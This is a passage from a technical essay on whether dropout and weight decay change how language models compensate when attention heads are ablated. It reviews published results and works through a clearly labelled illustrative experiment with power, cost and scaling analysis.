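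Matching the arms on loss or accuracy does not ensure that they use the same strategy, since both strategies can solve the training task. A researcher should therefore test which strategy each arm uses before ablating anything. For a language model, the repeated random tokens from the informal GPT-Neo test would serve as a simple check for copying. If the arms score very differently, comparing their copying heads is not a fair test of redundancy. Ablating both attention heads and MLP layers in every arm also helps to catch a function that has moved from one to the other.

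### Removing weights and units after training with a penalty

In *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019) imitated faulty hardware by setting random weights, convolutional filters or units to zero in networks trained with and without a weight penalty.

| Removed | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights | 54.5% | 84.8% |
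| 50% of filters | 51.4% | 79.9% |
| 60% of units | 69.1% | 93.5% |

The differences are large, and a weight penalty does not expose a network to randomly missing units during training as dropout does, so the familiarity problem is much smaller here. But Duddu and colleagues do not name the penalty they used for this comparison. The 93.5% is also higher than 91.55%, the best test accuracy they report for an intact network on FashionMNIST, the easier of their two datasets. It may therefore come from training images or a different dataset.

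They attribute the result to regularisation spreading information evenly over the weights, and cite the standard deviation of the weights, which was 0.048 with the penalty and 0.452 without it. This is weak evidence, since dividing every weight by ten would also divide the standard deviation by ten without spreading information any more evenly. Overfitting is at least as good an explanation, because the unregularised network was overfitted and Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalise badly are also more fragile.

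The type of penalty also mattered. With 68% of the units removed, a network trained with an L2 penalty kept 78.5% accuracy, while one trained with an L1 penalty kept 51.1%. The linear model predicts a difference in this direction because an L1 penalty on both layers is twice as large when four units share a signal equally as when one unit carries it, while an L2 penalty is the same in both cases.

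### Networks trained with noise

In 1990, Séquin and Clay found that randomly disabling hidden units during training made a network more tolerant of losing units. This method closely resembles dropout. Jim, Horne and Giles mention the result in a short history of noise in training.

Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, tested noise on the weights instead. They changed each weight by a random percentage every time it was used, with a maximum of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and reduced the noise as training converged. The networks learned either to recognise the 26 letters from 25 binary pixels or to tell eyes from other parts of a face. For each task and noise level, including zero, they trained 35 networks and then removed up to 25% of the weights at random.

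The networks trained with noise tolerated the damage better on both tasks. Murray and Edwards published these results only as curves, so the exact size of the effect is hard to state. On new faces, the accuracy of intact networks rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with 40% noise. Better generalisation may explain some of the robustness, although Murray and Edwards tested the damaged networks on the training data.

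Their explanation is close to the linear model's. For small noise, the average error gains a penalty proportional to

Σ T² · (∂o/∂T)²

where T is a weight and o is the network's output. T · ∂o/∂T is roughly the contribution of that weight, so the penalty is a sum of squared contributions, like dropout's, and rescaling the weights does not reduce it. Random changes of up to 40% have a variance of about 0.053, the same as dropout at p = 0.05. But they never set a weight to zero, so practice with missing weights cannot explain why these networks tolerated removal.

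The evidence on activation noise is weaker still. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (2024), a survey, lists tolerance of faulty units among the possible benefits of adding noise to hidden activations, but reports no measurements of it. Borras and colleagues found that networks can outgrow additive noise, which is a reason to doubt that the benefit is general.

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) report much better numbers from a modern experiment on weight noise in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so that training could not reduce the noise's effect just by scaling up the weights. After training, they added fresh noise of various strengths σ to the weights and measured accuracy on test images, averaging over three networks and ten noise samples.

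| σ in training | No noise in test | σ = 0.03 in test | σ = 0.05 in test | σ = 0.07 in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.03 | 79.0% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Training with noise clearly made networks more robust to noise, even when the test noise was stronger than the training noise. At every test strength, the best networks had been trained with more noise than the test used. Noise in training slightly lowered the accuracy of the intact networks, so higher initial accuracy does not explain the advantage.

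However, tolerating small changes to every weight is different from tolerating the loss of a component. In the linear model, 7% noise on the read-out weights gives an average squared error of about 0.005 if one unit carries the whole signal, and about 0.001 if four units share it. Both networks would easily tolerate this noise, but the first is four times as sensitive to losing its most important unit. Jacobson and colleagues tested noise but not removal, so their result is only indirect evidence about ablation sensitivity.

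### The missing comparison

There is much less evidence on weight decay and noise than on dropout, where some experiments removed heads and layers from transformers. None of the noise experiments above used a transformer, and none of the weight decay experiments on attention tested whether heads can replace one another.

The missing experiment is to train language models that differ only in the strength of their weight decay, then ablate their heads one at a time and jointly. Comparing the drop in performance from joint ablation with the sum of the drops from single ablations would help distinguish heads that duplicate each other from heads that divide the work, which rank cannot do.

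Bali and colleagues came closest to testing whether weight decay changes sensitivity to ablation, using matched models trained with Adam and AdamW. But they zeroed attention heads only one at a time and did not report whether the damage differed between the two optimisers. They released the weights of all 1,210 models.

A researcher could therefore run the joint ablations on the existing models without training new ones. The main limitation is that these models only allow a comparison between AdamW's weight decay and no decay, so they can't be used to test whether an effect grows with the strength of the decay. That would require training more models, and Han and colleagues' results suggest including some with decay above 0.1, since weaker decay had little effect on the loss.

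## A complete experiment worked through with numbers

The experiment in this section is an illustration. Its results and the spread between seeds used to plan it are invented. Only the costs come from real training runs.

The hypothesis is that training a GPT-2-small-sized model with dropout at p = 0.1 raises compensation for its late attention heads. Before training anything, the researcher chooses one main measure, the ratio of total repair to total direct effect on the indirect-object task. Resample ablation reduces a head's direct effect to about zero, so the ratio is

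R = 1 − (total fall in logit difference) / (total direct effect)

Each total adds up the results of removing the late heads one at a time, with the LayerNorm scale held fixed.

"Late heads" are the heads in layers 8 to 11 with a positive average direct effect. The researcher selects them on one set of sentences and measures R on another. Defining them by layer range and direct effect is safer than listing head numbers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows that heads attending to the previous token formed in quite different places in different seeds of Pythia-14M.

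### The arms

| Arm | Dropout | Weight decay | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0 | 0.1 | baseline |
| Loss-matched | 0 | 0.1 | earlier checkpoints of the baseline runs, with the same held-out loss as the dropout 0.1 arm |
| Dropout 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | the hypothesis |
| Dropout 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | whether the effect grows with the rate |
| High weight decay | 0 | 0.5 | whether another regulariser does the same |

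The dropout acts in the same places as GPT-2's. The loss-matched arm guards against mistaking a weaker model for a more redundant one.

The difference in loss is hard to predict. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, trained a GPT-2-style model without dropout and got a test loss of 3.641, compared with 3.692 for the same seed with dropout at 0.1. Thomas later trained two more models with dropout, using other seeds, and got 3.673 and 3.654, so the typical gap may be smaller than 0.05.

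The researcher also decides in advance to exclude a run only if its training crashes or its loss never recovers from a spike. The researcher then reports how many runs were excluded from each arm. Excluding a run because its R looks odd would bias the comparison.

### How many seeds

Each trained model provides one value of R, so the sample size is the number of models. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packet delays in one run. That run is still one experiment, and treating the delays as a million independent observations makes the error bars far too small. Similarly, measuring more heads or tokens describes one model more precisely but doesn't show how much a model trained with another seed would differ.

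Suppose the standard deviation of R between seeds is σ = 0.06, and the smallest difference worth detecting is δ = 0.10. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² = 2 · 7.84 · 0.36 ≈ 5.6

which rounds up to six seeds. The test is two-sided because dropout could also reduce compensation.

The formula treats σ as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from a few runs. When the calculation accounts for this, power is about 74% with six seeds and about 82% with seven, so the experiment uses seven.

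The estimate of σ matters more than this correction. It would normally come from a pilot, and the five GPT-2-small-sized models that Bali and colleagues trained with AdamW could serve as one if they can do the task. But small pilots tend to underestimate σ. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that an estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. If the true σ were 0.10 instead of 0.06, each arm would need about 17 seeds.

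They also compared two groups of five reinforcement learning runs, all using the same algorithm, and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031).

Sharing seeds across arms could reduce the number of runs needed, but only if models with the same initial weights end up with similar values of R. The closest evidence concerns loss. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) retrained the model with dropout while varying different sources of randomness.

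| What varied | Standard deviation of test loss, three runs each |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and training randomness | 0.019 |
| Initial weights only | 0.009 |
| Training randomness only | 0.006 |

These values are recalculated from the individual losses because the post's figures for the last two rows were not divided by the number of runs. Thomas concludes that most of the variation comes from the initial weights. This is plausible, but three runs are too few to show it. Even if both sources mattered equally, a gap at least this large (0.009 against 0.006) would appear in this direction about a third of the time. It is safer to share the seeds but plan as if sharing them did not help.

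### What it would cost

The loss-matched arm uses checkpoints from the baseline runs, so the experiment has four arms to train and 28 runs in total.

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32a*, documents a suitable run, which trained a 163-million-parameter model on 3.26 billion tokens using a rented machine with eight 40 GiB A100 GPUs. With dropout, this took 3 hours 24 minutes and cost about US$35. The run without dropout took 7% less time. By April 2026, price rises had increased the cost to more than $50 per run. Training 28 models would take about 92 hours of machine time and, at that price, cost about $1,400.

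However, 3.26 billion tokens may not be enough for this task. Name mover heads emerged in the Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000, or roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. If these heads haven't formed, other heads can't back them up. Training on 10 billion tokens at the same speed and price would cost about $4,300.

Faster code could reduce the cost a lot. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes Andrej Karpathy's program for training GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens with eight 80GB A100s. At $20 each, 28 runs would cost $560, though the researcher would have to check that the program supports dropout in the right places.

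The ablations add almost no compute. Suppose the researcher uses 1,000 sentences of 20 tokens and removes each of the 48 late heads one at a time, with 15 replacement inputs for resampling and one pass each for zeros and means. This takes about 16 million tokens per model, compared with 10 billion for training. Training fewer seeds to save money and running more ablations instead would therefore be a poor choice.

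### The invented results

Here is R for every model in the three arms that matter most:

| Arm | Seed 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Loss-matched | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Dropout 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The next table gives each arm's average over seeds. All values except the loss, the logit difference and R are fractions of the intact logit difference. The last two rows cover the three name movers and eight backups that the researcher identified in each model, using resample ablation.

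| Invented averages | No dropout | Loss-matched | Dropout 0.1 | Dropout 0.3 | High weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| Intact logit difference | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Total direct effect of late heads | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Total fall, resample | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Self-repair ratio R | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
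| Largest fall from one head, resample | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Total fall, zero | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Sum of 11 separate falls | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fall from removing all 11 together | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

#### Raw sensitivity

Under resample ablation, the total fall is 0.70 without dropout and 0.56 with dropout at 0.1, so the dropout models are a fifth less sensitive. The difference could come from smaller direct effects or from more repair. If only the direct effect had changed, the total fall would be 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. Smaller direct effects therefore account for about a quarter of the reduction and extra repair for the rest.

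The largest fall from ablating a single head shrinks further, from 0.24 to 0.15. If the extra repair were the same for every head, it would only reduce this fall to about 0.20. The dropout models therefore also seem to rely less on their most important head, which is the spreading the linear model predicts.

#### Self-repair

R is 0.11 higher with dropout at 0.1 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.18, from Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two arms have equal spread). At equal loss, the difference in R is 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16), so most of the effect remains when the models predict text equally well. Their intact logit differences are also equal, which is a better check that the models are matched because the ablations change this score.

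The baseline of 0.30 is unsurprising because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without any dropout. The hypothesis is about the increase over this baseline.

With one model per arm, the result would have depended heavily on the choice of seeds. Comparing seed 4 without dropout to seed 3 with it would have shown R falling by 0.06, while comparing seed 1 without dropout to seed 6 with it would have shown R rising by 0.27. Measuring either pair on a million tokens would have given a narrow interval around a misleading estimate.

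R is higher still at a dropout rate of 0.3, as expected if dropout causes the increase. But those models are much weaker and have no loss-matched comparison, so this adds only modest support. In the high-weight-decay arm, R is 0.01 lower than in the baseline, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.06 for the difference. This is decent evidence against an effect of 0.10 or more in either direction, at this strength of decay and this learning rate.

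#### Joint ablation

Removing all 11 heads together causes a fall of 0.65 without dropout and 0.64 with it, so both arms depend on the group about equally. But the falls from removing each head separately add up to 0.50 without dropout and 0.40 with it. The joint fall is therefore 1.3 times the sum of the separate falls without dropout, and 1.6 times with it. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 in the real GPT-2 small, although they used zero ablation.

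The higher ratio suggests stronger backups. To confirm this, the researcher should check whether ablating the name movers increases the backups' direct effects more in the dropout models.

The researcher also needs a control that removes 11 randomly chosen heads, with the same number from each layer. One random draw may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that, in Pythia 1B, the effect of such a control depended mainly on which heads the draw picked. It recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

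#### Zero against resample

With dropout at 0.1, the total fall is 80% of the baseline's under resample ablation and 70% under zero ablation. Exposure to zeros during training may explain the extra ten-point reduction under zero ablation, but not the main result, which uses resampled values.

These invented results support the hypothesis. Dropout at 0.1 raises compensation, and the effect remains at equal loss and does not depend on zero ablation. Dropout also distributes computation more evenly across the model, so compensation only partly explains why the models are less sensitive.

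### What other results would have meant

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| R rises under resample ablation and stays higher at equal loss | dropout raises compensation |
| Sensitivity falls but R does not rise | dropout spreads the signal, without more self-repair |
| Sensitivity falls under zero ablation only | the dropout models are used to zeros |
| The effect disappears at equal loss | the models differ in skill |
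| R rises only when the LayerNorm scale is free | normalisation causes the extra repair |
| R rises as much with high weight decay | the effect is not specific to dropout |
| R falls | dropout reduces compensation, perhaps because the signal is already spread out |
| The interval for R includes both 0 and 0.10 | inconclusive, so train more seeds |
| The whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10 | any effect on R is too small to matter here |

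Several patterns can occur together, as they did above, so the researcher should estimate the size of each effect instead of choosing a single row.

Results at equal loss are easy to misread. Suppose the difference in R had shrunk from 0.11 to 0.06, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.13. The difference would no longer be statistically significant, but it would not have disappeared. Support for the skill explanation requires a difference close to zero and an interval narrow enough to exclude a large effect.

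A null result is harder to establish than a positive one. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin before the experiment and claiming equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With seven seeds per arm, the interval extends about 0.07 on each side of the observed difference, so that difference would have to be within 0.03 of zero. If dropout had no effect, this would happen only about two times in three. Ten seeds per arm would raise the chance to nearly 90%. Adding the positive control, an arm that drops whole heads, would also make a null result more convincing.

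### A checklist for judging a study

- Do the arms differ only in the regulariser? In Bali and colleagues' listed settings for GPT-2-small-sized models, the runs with weight decay also had twice the learning rate of the runs without it. Their smaller models used the same learning rate for both.
- How many models did the researchers train per arm, and do the error bars describe variation between models or only between heads or tokens?
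- Did they choose the main measure, the number of seeds and the rule for excluding runs before seeing the results?
- Do they compare the arms at equal loss or equal task performance as well as at equal steps?
- Does the effect appear with a replacement value that neither arm met during training?
- Do they measure self-repair, or infer it from a small drop in performance?
- Do they hold the LayerNorm scale fixed in at least one version of the analysis?
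- Do they remove components jointly, with several random sets of the same size for comparison?
- Did they find the important heads separately in each model, using the same rule and a different set of prompts from the one used for measurement?
- If they report no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?

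## From small models to large ones

Suppose the experiment above showed that dropout raised self-repair by 0.11 in models the size of GPT-2 small. That result would be weak evidence about the models developers now pretrain, which are hundreds of times larger. The best reason to apply it to them would be a trend across several sizes that correctly predicted the effect at a new size before anyone had trained models of that size.

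A model's size could affect both how much it compensates for ablation without the regulariser and how much compensation the regulariser adds. Researchers have measured only the first effect.

### Larger models compensate less

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the indirect-object task. The researchers zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the most important. The same number of heads carries a different amount of signal in each model, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits.

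| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fall in logit difference | −0.05 (a slight rise) | 0.38 |
| Share repaired | 110% | 24% |
| Suppression of the right name in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Most of the repair in the small model came from heads that normally suppress the right name but did so less after the ablation. The large model has little of this suppression to reduce. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that much apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. Backups also helped less in the large model. In a second comparison, other attention heads made up about 80% of what remained after the drop in suppression at 410M, but only about 9% at 12B.

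Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across model sizes and families, and McGrath and colleagues found plenty of it in a 7-billion-parameter model. These results are compatible with the trend because they show that large models compensate, but don't show that they compensate as much as small ones.

Part of the trend may come from the larger models' shorter training relative to their size, rather than from size itself. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, roughly 300 billion tokens, which is about 700 tokens per parameter for the smallest of the six and 25 for the largest.

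If baseline compensation falls as models grow, dropout may add less compensation in a large model than in a small one. For example, if dropout raises compensation by a fixed proportion, an increase of 0.11 over a baseline of 0.30 becomes an increase of only 0.04 over a baseline of 0.10. Researchers should therefore report the effect both as a difference and as a proportion.

### Width, depth and the same dropout rate

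Dropout might build more redundancy in wider layers, which have more room for copies of a signal. Limited evidence supports this, as dropping heads during training protected translation models with 32 heads per layer more than models with 16. But the effect may have a limit. In the linear model at p = 0.1, the average error under dropout is 0.027 with four copies of a signal and 0.003 with 40. A network that already has many copies gains almost nothing from more, so dropout may change it less.

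The same dropout rate also affects layers of different widths differently. Dropping whole heads at p = 0.1 removes at least a third of a 12-head layer on about 2.6% of training steps. A 96-head layer almost never loses that large a share, because its losses stay fairly close to a tenth of its heads. Any particular three heads are still dropped together about once in a thousand steps, whatever the width. Ablating Liu and colleagues' dropout models, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, would be an easy first check on whether dropout's effect on sensitivity to ablation changes with size.

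A deeper network has more later layers that could respond to a missing component, but it doesn't necessarily compensate more. Pythia-12B is deeper than Pythia-410M and compensates much less. However, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that selected backup heads protected the output at every size.

Depth may also dilute dropout. In the usual placement, dropout acts on a layer's output just before it joins the residual stream, and the next layer normalises the stream before using it. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, derived that in wide networks this multiplies the next layer's average input by about

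1 / √(1 + κ · p/(1 − p))

where κ is the mean square of the masked output divided by that of the whole stream. At p = 0.1, the average input shrinks by 2.7% if κ is 0.5, but by only 0.3% if κ is 0.05. Each layer of a deep network probably adds a smaller share of the stream, so a single mask matters less. There are also more masks, though, and the formula covers one at a time.

Applying dropout after the normalisation keeps the average input unchanged for any κ. This would make the treatment more consistent across model sizes, but it would no longer match the dropout used in GPT-2.

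### One pass over the text or many

Small experiments often repeat a small dataset, whereas large models have mostly been trained on their text only once or a few times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) recommends a single pass when text is plentiful, and notes that dropout makes it hard for a model to memorise individual samples. Making memorisation harder helps little in a single pass, and Liu and colleagues' single-pass models did worse with dropout.

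Dropout becomes useful again when training data is repeated many times. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.8% with weight decay at 0.1, 50.0% with weight decay at 0.5, and 51.3% with dropout at 0.1 in the MLP layers. Dropout at 0.1 in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but did not improve the benchmark results much.

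An ablation experiment on repeated text will probably overstate what dropout does to a large model trained on fresh text, because part of the effect may come from reduced overfitting.

### How developers regularise large models

Recent pretraining recipes usually omit dropout and set weight decay to about 0.1. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) uses these defaults for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLP blocks on each token. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a weight decay of 0.1 for an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish these settings.

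An experiment on dropout would therefore help to explain GPT-2 more than it would help to explain current models.

Dropout could come back into use. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on texts of up to 2,000 tokens. As training went on, the models got worse at handling longer texts. Weight decay sped up this decline, and dropout slowed it. They also continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, adding dropout and using 4,000-token texts. The model could then find a planted fact in inputs 64 times as long as those texts.

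Weight decay seems to serve a different purpose when a model trains on its data once than when it trains on the same data repeatedly. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) argues that overfitting is unlikely when training tokens far outnumber weights, and that decay mainly stabilises training and lowers the final loss. Shrinking the decay in step with the learning rate let a 932-million-parameter model reach the same loss in about 30% fewer steps. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that weight decay helped little in one pass over the data but was useful over many. The models in that study learn by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

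### Strong weight decay when text is scarce

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%, so developers may repeat text more often. Kim and colleagues imitated this shortage of text with 200 million tokens, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 million in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Both teams tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes through the text separately for each model size.

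| Study | Parameters | Best weight decay λ | Learning rate η | η · λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 150M | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| | 300M | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0048 |
| | 600M | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| | 1.4B | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| Xu and colleagues | 72M | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0040 |
| | 140M | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| | 257M | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| | 664M | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
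| | 1.4B | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

The best weight decay values are up to 32 times the usual 0.1. When Kim and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1, their 1.4B model did worse than their 600M model. When they tuned it, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards a fitted limit of 3.43. Xu and colleagues' 257M model had a loss of 3.88 with weight decay at 0.1 and 3.42 with the tuned settings. That improvement doesn't come from weight decay alone, because the learning rate and the number of passes also changed. These runs also used dropout at 0.1, so they cannot show what weight decay does without dropout.

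In Xu and colleagues' series, the best weight decay rises eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, but η · λ (last column), which sets the effective learning rate, does not rise. Part of the increase in decay may just offset the lower learning rates.

More text also lowers the best decay. With 400 million tokens, it was 0.8 for the 1.4B model and the usual 0.1 for the 72M model. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a formula to searches at 110 combinations of text, model size and passes:

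best λ ∝ (parameters)^0.40 · (passes)^0.66 / (unique tokens)^0.87

Doubling the model's size raises the best weight decay by about 32%, and doubling the amount of training text lowers it by about 45%. Making both ten times larger lowers the best decay under the formula by about two thirds. Larger models therefore need stronger decay only when the amount of text stays fixed.

The cleanest comparison comes from Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, who changed the weight decay and held the other training settings constant. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for a single pass, and models with 25 million to 500 million for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds an overfitting penalty to the loss:

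penalty = P · (passes − 1) · (parameters / unique tokens)

The losses in the table come from putting a 250M model into their fitted formulas.

| Weight decay | P | Loss, one pass over 6 billion tokens | Loss, 16 passes over 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 2.82 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 2.85 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.97 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.56 | 3.7 |

Stronger weight decay always reduces the overfitting penalty, but it also raises the loss on fresh text. The best setting is therefore 0.1 for a single pass over the training data and 1.0 for 16 passes.

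### Why weight decay is the better regulariser to test now

Developers already use weight decay in most large models, and they may raise it tenfold or more if they start repeating training text heavily. Nobody has shown whether this would change how models respond to ablation, but in the linear model, weight decay on both layers can favour using fewer units when the copies are imperfect. If that happens in transformers, ablation results from models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 might not hold for later models trained with more.

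Weight decay also makes the main confound easier to avoid, because models trained with very different decay can reach almost the same loss in the same number of steps. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' tests, two 350-million-parameter models each made six passes over 250 million tokens. Perplexity was 23.38 with decay at 0.1 and 22.93 with decay at 1.0, a difference in loss of 0.02. The formulas can suggest decay values that give similar losses at other sizes.

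### Training a ladder of sizes

A ladder is a series of models that differ in size but follow the same recipe. Xu and colleagues scaled the width and the number of layers by the same factor and kept the head size fixed. For an ablation experiment, the number of tokens per parameter and the number of passes should also be the same at every size, to avoid the problem with the Pythia comparison.

The researcher should train models of at least three sizes, each at several weight decay strengths, such as Lovelace and colleagues' 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. A decay of 1.0 may be strong for one size and moderate for another. With these runs, the researcher can compare sizes at the same decay and at the same multiple of each size's best decay.

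The next step is to fit how the effect changes with size. Let Δ be the self-repair ratio R at a decay of 1.0 minus R at 0.1. A simple trend is

Δ = a + b · log(parameters)

In an invented example, Δ is −0.12 at 80 million parameters, −0.09 at 240 million and −0.06 at 720 million. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of parameter count predicts −0.03 at 2.2 billion, whereas a constant effect would be −0.09. The researcher should write down both predictions before training the larger models.

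Three sizes may not be enough to tell these predictions apart. With seven seeds per arm and the spread assumed in the worked experiment, each Δ has a standard error of 0.032. Extending the fitted line to the next size up gives a prediction with a standard error of 0.049 and a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.07, so the effect at that size could disappear or be as large as it was in the smallest models. Adding two smaller sizes would reduce the prediction's standard error to 0.034 and make the slope distinguishable from zero. This would take little extra compute, since a model a third of the size, trained on a third of the text, needs about a ninth as much. If such small models cannot do the task, doubling the number of seeds would make the prediction about as precise.

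Research on loss shows that this kind of prediction can work. Lovelace and colleagues predicted the compute budgets at which strong decay would overtake standard decay, then tested the predictions with models of up to 5 billion parameters. The two settings performed about equally near the predicted budgets, and strong decay was clearly better beyond them. Baron and colleagues' formula chose nearly optimal settings for a run with 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. But when they used their fits without ensembling (averaging several models' predictions), the actual loss drifted above the predicted loss at larger budgets. They suggest this happened because the model sizes or the number of passes went far beyond the fitted range. Predicting one size ahead, training that model, and refitting is therefore safer.

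Self-repair may also change less smoothly than loss. In the three smallest models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, the attention heads' response roughly offset the damage left after the release of suppression. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, it offset only about a tenth of that damage. Extrapolating from the three smallest models would not have predicted this drop, so a series of models that ends below 2 billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger ones.

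When training a larger model from scratch is too expensive, a researcher can branch from an existing one. Vasylenko and colleagues needed only 1 billion tokens to continue training SmolLM3-3B with dropout. Continuing one copy at a weight decay of 0.1 and another at 1.0 would extend the comparison to a larger size with little compute, although branching late in training tests only components that have already formed. The amount of decay applied would also be small. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand steps at a weight decay of 1.0 shrink a weight with no gradient by only about 10%.
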